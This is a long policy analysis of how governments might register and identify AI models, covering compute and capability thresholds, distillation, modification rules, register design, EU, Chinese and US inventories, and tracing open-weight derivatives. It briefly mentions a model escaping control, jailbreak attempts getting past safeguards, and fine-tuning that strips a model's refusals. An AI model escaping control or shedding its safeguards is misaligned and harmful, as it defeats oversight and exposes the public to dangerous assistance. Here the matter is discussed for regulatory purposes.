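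Measured capability is closer to what a regulator cares about, since it would also identify a small model with dangerous skills. The executive order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how good models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can't see the threshold, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a company would have little ability to challenge a decision based on a classified record with no defined standard. Secrecy has a purpose, because a published test is easier to train for. The test covers only cyber operations, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking could fall outside the order.

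A capability threshold also puts evaluation before the inventory, because nobody knows whether a model belongs on the list until someone has tested it. But regulators can't require the test unless they know the model exists. A more practical approach is to use an easily measured quantity such as compute to decide which models to test, and capability to decide what happens to them. Anthropic also starts from compute, and suggests adding a capability threshold later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

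The EU's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended use, not the size of the model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidance from May would give great weight to the provider's instructions and advertising. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system would count as high-risk. The distinctions can be fine. A tool that writes a job advert from qualifications chosen by a human could be exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications is high-risk. The intended-use test covers a simple program that rejects job applicants, which a compute threshold would miss. Its weakness is that users may ignore the instructions, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved. The EU recently delayed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI safety components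 in products such as medical devices.

A regulator can use user numbers to identify the systems whose faults would affect the most people. Under an annex to the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has a large impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and it may weigh this when it designates a model. But a regulator can't use user numbers to decide which products need a licence before release, because those products have no users yet. The developer of an open-weight model may never know how many people run it. A powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory has no outside users, but it could still escape control or be stolen.

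Revenue and spending limits spare small firms the heavier paperwork. In California, any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about it, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing would be exempt from the heavier duties. Anthropic's proposal would cover that start-up if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, but would place no duties on a company below both its revenue and spending limits, however dangerous the company's model. The California legislature acknowledged in the law itself that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

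### Why compute thresholds age

A compute threshold stays fixed while developers learn to get more from each operation. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^25 in about two years at the slowest, or seven months at the fastest. The range is too wide for a legislator to use it to schedule updates to the threshold, but even the slow estimate means that a threshold can be out of date soon after the law takes effect.

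A compute threshold meant to catch dangerous models has to keep falling. Eventually it covers training runs small enough for computers that nobody monitors. *The Closing Window* considers the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governing AI through compute would probably be unworkable.

Distillation can also keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computing. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then distils it into a small one with a further 5 × 10^24. If only its own training run counts, the small model is below the European, Californian and New York thresholds, even though it may be nearly as capable as the large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*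 (2025) describes this as decoupling what a deployed model can do from the original training run.

New York's legislators had seen the problem. The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act defined knowledge distillation and identified large developers partly by their spending on computing, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 does not define distillation. It closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

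Developers also do more and more training after the first large run. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards its successes. The newer laws in California and New York handle this fairly well by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, so a developer can't stay under the 10^26 threshold by splitting the work into stages.

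Thresholds based on training compute don't count the computing used to run a model. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that compensates by using more computing when it runs. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code all leave out this additional computing.

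The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), thinks inference scaling, which means using more computing when a model is run, threatens the whole approach of setting thresholds by training compute, though there are limits to how far a weak model can get this way. If a GPT-4-level model were run with 100,000 times the usual computing, much of it might be wasted, because the gains level off until researchers find a way to use more. As a possible repair, Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold. The rules would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of initial training, and also models above perhaps 10^24 FLOP if their developers had trained them to make good use of long reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* instead suggests a score that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with a weight. With equal weights, a tenfold increase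 in inference compute would offset a tenfold reduction in training compute.

Ord's version would be easier to register. The developer knows how it trained the model, but the amount of computing used to run the model depends on whoever is running it and can change from one question to the next. A score based on that amount would apply to a single deployment, so an open-weight model could have thousands of different scores.

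### How many models would cross the line

A threshold also determines how much work the regulator has. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That is nearly 60 new models a year between 2027 and 2030. The FDA approves about 50 drugs with new active molecules in a typical year and spends most of a year reviewing each one. A licensing agency could handle that many models only with a staff roughly the size of the FDA's or with much faster reviews.

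The numbers are already larger at lower thresholds. By July 2025, according to The Stack, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the intermediate threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Epoch's forecast, from May 2025, covers only models it considers notable, so it leaves out most derivatives. A law that also counted derivatives would produce a far longer list.

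*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher European threshold to spare their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

People disagree about whether a training-compute threshold should identify the most advanced models or the dangerous ones. A threshold for the most advanced models has to rise as companies spend more on training, while one for dangerous models has to fall as training methods improve. The AI Act leans towards the first purpose, because it applies to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that level to move. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become harmless when a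 better model comes out. Suppose such a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and two years later 10^25 is enough. If a government had meanwhile raised its threshold to 10^27 to keep its list short, the new model would fall below it by a factor of a hundred.

The danger line makes more sense for a licence meant to prevent disasters, even though the regulator's list would grow every year. The agency could keep the work manageable by asking for little more than a name and a contact for models near the bottom of the range, and saving detailed reviews for models that did badly on a first test. California has left the question open. From January 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

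### When a change makes a new entry

Developers keep altering an AI model after its release, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. A register of models therefore needs rules for which changes require a new entry, which require an update, and which require neither.

Under EU rules, whether further training creates a new model depends on who does it. If the original developer trains its model further, it legally remains the same model, and the duty to assess its risks continues throughout its life. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one, and responsible for it, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original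 figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new provider has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on the full risk duties if the original was a systemic-risk model.

Very few people who fine-tune a model will use a third of its original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If a company fine-tunes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 1 per cent of that, or 3 × 10^23, it is far below the one-third line. Had it used the same compute to train a language model from scratch, it would have been over the threshold for a general-purpose model. In the invented example, probably none of the 200 derivatives would need an entry.

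The European Commission set the threshold this high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that most developers should be able to build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. That is sensible for a firm teaching a model its product catalogue, but it works badly for removed safeguards. Fine-tuning can strip out the protections that a developer trained into a model, as Ansari points out, and this takes far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that an alteration that used little compute had significantly changed the risk, but someone who relied on the threshold would not expect to hear from the Commission.

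California and New York require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but they don't define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they apply it. McKernon and colleagues propose a more precise rule. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by a set margin, for example 20 per cent in size, or came out more than about three years after the family's first registration. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. A developer could therefore report only the name of a version that was the same size but had its safeguards removed, unless that version also showed a specific new dangerous ability.

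Anthropic's framework covers that case. A developer would have to publish a new account of its tests whenever it released a covered model that was materially more capable in one of four areas of risk, or that had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. A change in capability or safeguards would therefore require a new entry, regardless of how much computing it took. But the framework would bind only large developers, so it would rarely apply to outsiders who strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

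A new tool is harder to account for, because adding one can leave the model's weights unchanged. If a company connects its chatbot to a bank's payment system, the chatbot can now lose people's money, but a register of models would show no change. A register of systems would need an update. It would still need a rule about which tools count, or companies would have to file for additions as minor as a calculator.

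The FDA has faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, because their makers want to keep retraining them. The maker of a cleared device normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in what the device is for. In 2022 Congress added an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued guidance on using it for AI software in December 2024. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

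Suppose a firm sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the firm to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner and ship the new version, as long as it still finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the firm wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because that is a different use.

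The Commission's one-third rule measures the effort that went into a change, while the FDA looks at its effect. The FDA's method is better at catching small changes with large consequences, and it spares firms a new application when a large change is harmless. But it relies on knowing what the device is for and having a test that shows whether it still works, and a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Its developer and the regulator would have to agree in advance on which dangerous abilities and safeguards to test after every change, and on how far each score could move before the model needed a new entry.

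## Building the register

Once a government has decided what an entry represents and which models need one, it has to get people to fill in the form. McKernon and colleagues have described in detail how this could work for frontier models, from the first filing to the fines. No government has built the register they propose, so the evidence on what goes wrong comes from registers with a different scope, mostly lists of the AI that public bodies use.

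### Who files, and when

In this design, the developer must register a model before the public can download it or use it over the internet. The developer must be a legal entity with a registered address and an emergency contact. Because only released models are registered, a company that trains ten experimental versions and releases one has to file only once. The entry is also more accurate than one filed at the start of training, when nobody knows how much computing the fine-tuning will take or what the tests will find.

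The drawback is that officials don't learn about models that a company uses only internally, however dangerous they are. McKernon and colleagues accept this, though they point out that American companies must register a pesticide before they manufacture it, and that nuclear regulators review a power plant from the design stage. They would like governments to eventually see AI models during development too, but think this would take far more staff and more cooperation from developers. A government that wanted to license training runs would need a first filing before training began, and the developer could complete the entry later.

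### What goes in an entry

The table shows a filled-in entry for an invented model, using the fields that McKernon and colleagues propose.

| Field | Specimen entry | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield AI Ltd, Leeds, with company number and a 24-hour telephone line | Serve legal papers, or call in an emergency |
| Model | Tern family, version Tern 3 Large, register number 00417 | Tell versions apart |
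| Status | On the market since 9 March 2027 | Ignore withdrawn models |
| Openness | Weights and code closed, access through a paid online service | Know whether the developer can still withdraw it |
| Size | 2.5 trillion weights, of which 400 billion are active on average | Estimate ability, check the compute figure |
| Training data | 50 trillion word fragments, text and images, no biological data | Notice training in a dangerous field |
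| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the first run, 0.2 × 10^26 afterwards | Apply legal thresholds |
| Architecture | Transformer with 120 layers, reads text and images, writes text | Compare it with similar models |
| Hardware | Cluster capable of 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, model runs on one named cloud service | Know which supplier to contact |
| Security | Weights encrypted, 14 employees have access, outside audit in October 2026 | Judge the risk of theft |
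| Evaluations | Cyber and biology tests, summary attached; 3 of 50 attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded | Decide what to test first |
| Purpose | Office assistant and programming tool, also suitable for tutoring | Find models used in sensitive work |
| Monitoring | Automatic misuse filter, with written rules on when to alert the authorities | Check what happens after an incident |

Officials can check some of these figures against each other. Multiplying the number of active weights by the number of word fragments, and then by six, gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches what Larkfield declared for its first run. If Larkfield had declared 8 × 10^25 in total to stay below a threshold of 10^26, it would also have had to lie about the model's size or the amount of data. McKernon and colleagues would require the compute figure to be within 10 per cent of an independent assessment, and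 the data figure to be within 5 per cent of the true amount.

The form leaves out the location of the data centres, the detailed design of the hardware, and the source and copyright status of the training data. Developers guard this information closely, and the designers expected a dispute over it that could delay the whole register. The form also doesn't require any particular test. Larkfield has to report the evaluations it ran, but if it had run none on biology, it could have said so and registered anyway. This is a weakness in a register meant to help officials find dangerous models, because a developer that tests less has less to explain. The designers plan to make evaluations compulsory once better ones exist.

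### Why the register would not be a licence

McKernon and colleagues want the register kept free of licensing requirements because they think licences suit mature industries, where people know how to reduce the risks. When they wrote in 2024, AI evaluations, security standards and incident reporting were all immature, so an authority that relied on them to refuse licences would be enforcing rules whose effects were poorly understood. Licensing would also require more money and staff, slow down releases, and meet more resistance from developers. A register could collect the information needed to write better rules, and a government could add licensing separately if it proved wise.

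Keeping the two apart probably also makes developers more honest in their entries. Larkfield has less reason to play down those three successful attacks if nobody can refuse it permission because of them. But developers may not trust the separation to last, and could reasonably suspect that what they file this year will be used as evidence in a later licensing decision. McKernon and colleagues insist that the register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licensing, audits of laboratories and mandatory off switches among the things it could make possible. They also recognise that developers may avoid filing to escape further regulation.

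### Who may read the entries

The public could look up only whether Larkfield had registered Tern 3 Large, and only approved officials could read the rest. Some fields are trade secrets, because a rival that knew the model's size, data and computing could skip expensive experiments. Others could help criminals. For example, a description of the attacks that got past the safeguards would help someone planning an attack at least as much as it would help an official. McKernon and colleagues add that a confidential register would be quicker to set up, because it needs less legal work and companies would object less.

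Confidentiality depends on the government's own security. A register puts information in one place that a spy would otherwise have to steal from several companies. Governments have lost sensitive files before, as in 2015, when hackers based in China broke into the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach that affected 22.1 million records. The surest protection is not to hold the information, which is a good reason to leave out data centres' addresses. Officials could also keep the riskiest details in a second, better-protected list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of how the US tax agency lists its own AI, suggests this for criminal investigators, with a brief entry in the main inventory and a fuller one elsewhere.

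Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A former employee, a competitor or an academic may know facts that contradict an entry, but can't report the error without seeing the entry. Publishing the developer, version, status, openness and purpose would let outsiders check those fields and would do Larkfield very little harm, since it presumably advertises most of them already. The case for confidentiality is strong for the size, computing, security and evaluation fields.

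### Keeping entries current and making developers file

Larkfield might move its model to another cloud service, relax its security or release the weights. McKernon and colleagues would make every developer confirm or correct its entries twice a year, even if nothing had changed. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports that would include plans for the following six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reporting would burden developers constantly and add little, while yearly updates would leave entries out of date in a fast-moving field.

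Six months is too long to wait for reports of some changes. If Larkfield released its model's weights the day after filing an update, thousands of people could have copies before the next update was due. The US tax agency tells its staff to check their AI entries at least once a year and also to report any change that makes an entry inaccurate. Regulators could set similar rules for an AI register and require immediate notice of changes to openness or security.

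The design fines developers that don't file, based on their annual turnover and on how serious and frequent the offence is. At a hypothetical rate of 1 per cent, a company with $20 billion in turnover would pay $200 million and one with $5 million would pay $50,000. A start-up with no sales would pay nothing, so the authority would also need the option of a fixed daily fine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, provides a similar daily penalty for AI systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises directly. The office can charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day that it defies a decision, which would be at most about $2.7 million a day for the company with $20 billion.

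McKernon and colleagues rely more on customers than on fines to get developers to register. Users who failed to check that a covered model was registered could themselves be fined. The authority would run a public search page and issue digital certificates, like those behind the padlock in a web browser. The duty to check might begin six to twelve months after the register opened. Individual chatbot users would rarely be prosecuted, but phone makers and search engines would demand a guarantee of registration from their suppliers, and an unregistered developer would lose its largest customers. This would need far fewer inspectors than pursuing developers one by one.

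Most models are too small to need an entry, so a hospital that searches the register for a model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is exempt or the developer has broken the law. A supplier can promise in the contract that its model is exempt, but a hospital that downloads an open-weight model may have no supplier to ask. One solution is to make developers register their claim to an exemption too.

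### Europe's register has a law but no database

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to register itself and its system in an EU database before putting most kinds of high-risk system on the market, according to SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), an online copy of the Act's text. A provider that works in one of the listed areas, such as hiring, but concludes that its system isn't high-risk must also register. Officials can therefore see which providers have exempted themselves and ask for their reasoning.

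The Commission tried to drop this second duty in amendments it proposed in November 2025. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole. The final law of July 2026 kept the duty and shortened the form. That was the better choice, because a company that wrongly exempted itself would otherwise have been invisible to officials.

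The database was due to open in August 2026. The July amendments delayed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, but according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers only the first three sections of the relevant chapter. The registration duty is in a later section, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists it as formally applicable from 2 August 2026. Yet Henning (2026) reported in Euractiv's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027.

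Formally, companies have had to register since August in a database that doesn't exist. They can reasonably argue that nothing yet meets the definition of a high-risk system, because the provisions that define it are among those postponed. No sensible authority would fine a company for failing to register. But more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the database still has no entries.

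When the database opens, systems for policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section with fewer fields, and member states will keep separate national registers for critical infrastructure, according to *Database Registration*, an unofficial guide to the Act. Anyone who wants a full count will have to combine these records.

### China and the cities

China announced its algorithm register in 2021 and extended the rules in 2022 and 2023. According to McKernon and colleagues, developers must file if their algorithms generate new content or could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They have ten days after launch to submit basic information, including the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. The register is mainly meant to manage AI's effect on public opinion, so it is a poor way to identify models that could help make a weapon.

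Generative AI services offered to the public also need a separate filing, which requires the provider to pass a security assessment before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that 302 services had completed it by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Companies evidently file promptly when they can't launch otherwise. But this filing is effectively a licence, and outsiders can't tell from the total how many services exist, because it counts only those that passed.

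New York City took a narrower approach. Under a 2019 mayoral order, city agencies must list algorithmic tools that rely on complex data analysis, support agency decisions and have a material effect on the public. At first, the entries gave little more than a tool's name, agency, purpose and starting date. The city later added details such as the training data and whether the tool stores identifying information. Amsterdam and Helsinki also have registers of their local governments' algorithms. These registers are useful to residents who want to know how their city makes decisions, but they don't cover private companies, and each agency judges for itself whether its tools qualify.

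A government can struggle to fill a register even when it orders its own departments to file entries. Britain made its algorithm register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but the register held only 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

### What auditors found in the American inventories

An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Each entry is a "use case", one application of AI to a particular task. Auditors and researchers have examined these lists closely, so they are the best evidence on how AI inventories go wrong.

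The inventory has grown fast. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, counted roughly 700 entries in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 entries for 2025 and an increase of 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 per cent. Both use the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024.

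Part of the growth is only better reporting. NASA listed 425 use cases in 2025, which FedScoop calls a rise of roughly 2,260 per cent, so it must have listed about 18 the year before. NASA is unlikely to have started some 400 uses of AI in a single year, and its increase accounts for more than a quarter of the government's total increase from 2,133.

The inventories also leave out a lot on purpose. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), told agencies to report ordinary commercial AI products in consolidated form because listing every instance was no longer feasible. Agencies can also withhold sensitive uses from the public. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published 49 use cases in 2024 but had 107 on its internal list.

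Many of the published entries are incomplete. Agencies must give information on testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, meaning those that form the principal basis for important decisions. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of this information. Outside researchers could discover this only because the government publishes the inventory.

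The lack of permanent identification numbers also makes entries hard to track from year to year. Brookings had to match them by agency and name, and matched a little over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025. Agencies had removed 32 of those from the most closely supervised category, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Nobody knows how many of the unmatched entries changed in the same way. Serial numbers cost almost nothing, and any new register should assign one to each entry from the first day.

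GAO examined the IRS inventory in the most detail. The IRS listed 10 use cases in August 2022 and 126 active ones in June 2025. GAO found at least one problem in each of 62 entries. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth didn't show whether the AI was active or what stage it had reached. One entry combined three different uses of a tool for choosing tax returns to audit. IRS officials defended this by saying that all three had a similar goal, an example of the long-standing problem of deciding what counts as one entry.

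The IRS also recorded some use cases late. It had started 43 of them before it published its first inventory in August 2022, but didn't add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a system for spotting employees who might be security threats, which didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025.

Some tools were missing from the inventory altogether. The IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told GAO they hadn't known the service involved AI. The criminal investigation unit had left out several tools for gathering online information about suspects. Its staff knew about the inventory but didn't realise it covered software from contractors, and they worried about revealing too much to colleagues outside law enforcement. The instructions were unclear, and in early 2025 the IRS stopped reviewing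 the quality of entries because it had lost staff, so the gaps don't look like deliberate deception. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none, which seems right if someone later completes it.

Other agencies have had similar problems. GAO's earlier audit of the 2022 inventories found that 5 agencies had given comprehensive information and 15 had not, and that two had listed things that were not AI. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reported that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. It published its first in March 2026, with seven use cases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small-business programmes, says officials could not work out why the earlier inventories were missing because the staff responsible had changed and left too few records. GAO responded with a recommendation.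 A private developer would have more to hide than these agencies and more to lose by filing, so a register of private AI without penalties would probably do worse.

### Bringing in the systems that already exist

McKernon and colleagues avoid most of this problem by setting their threshold above the models already on the market. The EU will instead exempt most existing systems. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, those rules, including registration, will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A hiring tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps the same basic design may never have to appear in the database.

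Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes a member of the European Parliament who warned that this rewards companies for launching systems before the rules start, especially riskier systems, which would carry the most obligations. Exempting existing systems also leaves a lasting gap in the register. The expense of redesigning old products is a fair reason to exempt them from new standards, but it doesn't justify excusing their makers from filing a short form. A law could waive the standards and still require each system's name, purpose and contact.

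Six months would probably be enough for that much, since American chemical companies reported most of their products for the first national inventory in about five months in 1978. Developers could have longer for the fields that need new measurements.

Some companies will miss the deadline by accident, as the IRS did. If admitting this brings a fine of 1 per cent of turnover, a company that finds a forgotten system a month late has a strong reason to keep quiet. The amended AI Act lets national authorities issue warnings instead of fines, and lets the AI Office close a case if a company makes binding commitments, so a late filer may get off lightly but can't count on it. A clearer rule would waive the fine for anyone who files voluntarily before a published date, and charge it in full if officials find the system first. The date has to be final, or companies will wait for another amnesty.

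### Signs that a register is failing

Officials can most easily spot an incomplete register by its length, provided they know roughly how many entries to expect. Epoch AI, for example, forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If a register with that threshold had eight entries that January, and had not exempted models already on sale, most developers would be ignoring it. A sudden jump in entries can also show that earlier lists were incomplete. NASA's 425 entries suggest that its previous list missed a great deal.

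Stale entries take more work to find. Officials can count how many developers have missed their last update, but that count misses developers who confirm an old entry without reading it. A better test is to pick 50 entries at random and call the contacts. If ten phone numbers don't work, or ten models have been off the market for a year, the rest of the register probably has a similar share of bad entries. Officials can also measure the delay between the day a system came into use and the day it appeared on the list, as GAO did at the IRS. If that delay is growing, the register is falling behind even if the number of entries keeps rising.

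The most serious test of the register's completeness is whether it lists the systems involved in accidents. Suppose the authority learns of 40 accidents involving AI systems that should be registered, and 12 of them involve systems that aren't. That would suggest that about 30 per cent of systems are missing, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points because there are so few cases. The true share could be lower if unlisted systems are more dangerous than listed ones. It could also be higher, because a company that never registered its system is unlikely to report an accident with it.

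## Finding the systems nobody has listed

Companies register their products when they could lose customers or be fined for not doing so. Many of the people who alter and run open-weight models have no customers and don't expect to be fined. In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a new model's weights on a Monday and registers it the same day. By Friday the register still lists only the original model, but 40,000 people have downloaded it. A student has put it on a laptop, a firm in Brazil has built it into a customer-service tool, and someone has trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests and posted the result under a pseudonym.

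The company can't fill in the rest because it has no contract with any of these people and no list of customers, and anyone can copy the files to another computer without leaving a record. The student will never release anything, so a rule that requires registration before release doesn't apply. Nightheron did release something, but has no company number or 24-hour telephone line to put on the form, and may live in a country that has no such law. Officials who want to know about these systems therefore have to look for them.

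### Three million models

People share open-weight models mainly on the website of Hugging Face, an American company. It had more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports from the company's own figures that the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the first seven months of the year. That is an increase of about 2,500 a day. The code-sharing site GitHub had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, though many are presumably software for using models.

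Nobody knows how many of the 3 million models are derivatives, because uploaders choose whether to name a model's parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million Hugging Face models and could compare the terms of use in some 320,000 pairs of parent and child. A merged model can have two parents, so it can be counted twice, but merging is fairly rare, and probably about a sixth of the models had a declared parent. Undeclared derivatives would raise that share.

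The largest family descends from Qwen, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, and by the end of November there were more than 170,000. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own August figure as over 300,000. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In March Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model that its uploader had tagged with the name.

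Hardly anyone uses most of these models. According to The AI Wire, 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads, while about 44,000 models, or 1.5 per cent of the total, account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found more models with over 200 downloads, 851,000 out of 1.88 million. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two sources must count them differently.

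Analyses by Hugging Face and by Longpre and colleagues both found that a few models dominate downloads. Longpre and colleagues combined the lists of each week's 200 most popular models over five years, and the resulting 2,875 models accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face later attributed the same 49.6 per cent to just 200 models, apparently because it misread that finding.

A model's download count is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. Some downloads are also automatic. Longpre and colleagues mention a widely used program that fetches an old, small model whenever its makers test it. A regulator that listed only the most downloaded models would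 therefore list mostly small, old ones that can't do much harm.

Estimates of the Chinese share of downloads vary widely. Longpre and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers with 15.8 per cent. Hugging Face puts the Chinese share over a similar period at 41 per cent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models and attributes 1.15 billion of their 2.04 billion downloads up to March 2026, or 56 per cent, to Chinese models.

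Much of this disagreement is about whom to credit for a download. When somebody in Canada compresses a Qwen model and posts it, Longpre and colleagues can count the downloads under that person's name, whereas Lambert and Brand count only the original models. Chinese companies evidently make most of the language models that other people build on, but those other people often post the modified versions. Longpre and colleagues found that 58 per cent of recent downloads were of models from unaffiliated individuals or from online groups with no home country. For most downloads, a regulator couldn't tell from the account that posted the model which country's law applies.

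### Where officials can look

Hosting platforms are the obvious place to start, because a program can read every public page and collect each model's uploader, date, size and often the parent model it was derived from. Laufer and colleagues used such data to draw family trees of models. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, and some trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

Documentation gets thinner further down the family tree of models, so officials would learn least about the models that differ most from anything on the register. A third of all models had no model card, the document that is supposed to explain what a model does and its risks. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had a card with wording that shows software wrote it.

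A crawl of Hugging Face also leaves out other hosts, such as the Chinese site ModelScope, and everything that happens after a download. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and run it for many users. That would count as one download, the same as a download to the student's laptop.

Businesses that run open models for other people have better evidence of use. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, gave Lambert and Brand figures on how much text each model handled. In the data, Chinese models' share of the open-model total rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months. But the figures covered only the ten busiest models each month, and Longpre and colleagues decided not to use OpenRouter because its users and models are too unrepresentative. A regulator with legal powers could demand fuller records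 from every large cloud company, though these would still omit models that people run on their own machines.

Cloud companies' records are most useful for finding new base models, whose very large training runs Carpenter and Ezell expect the companies to notice. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a good AI chip, a run of 10^25 FLOP would keep 10,000 chips busy for 29 days, which any cloud company would notice. Fine-tuning with 10^21 FLOP would take eight of these chips less than four days and look like any other small order. Records of chip sales can identify developers that own enough hardware to avoid renting, but not what they do with it.

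App stores know who sells each app and could ask which model it uses, but they would miss websites and the software that companies write for their own staff. Purchasing records from hospitals and government departments would cover some of these systems, but wouldn't list free models. Regulators can ask about free models in surveys, though the person who answers may not know about them, as happened at the US tax agency. Hugging Face reports that over 30 per cent of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on its site. This suggests that many of them use open models, but an account doesn't show which product contains which model.

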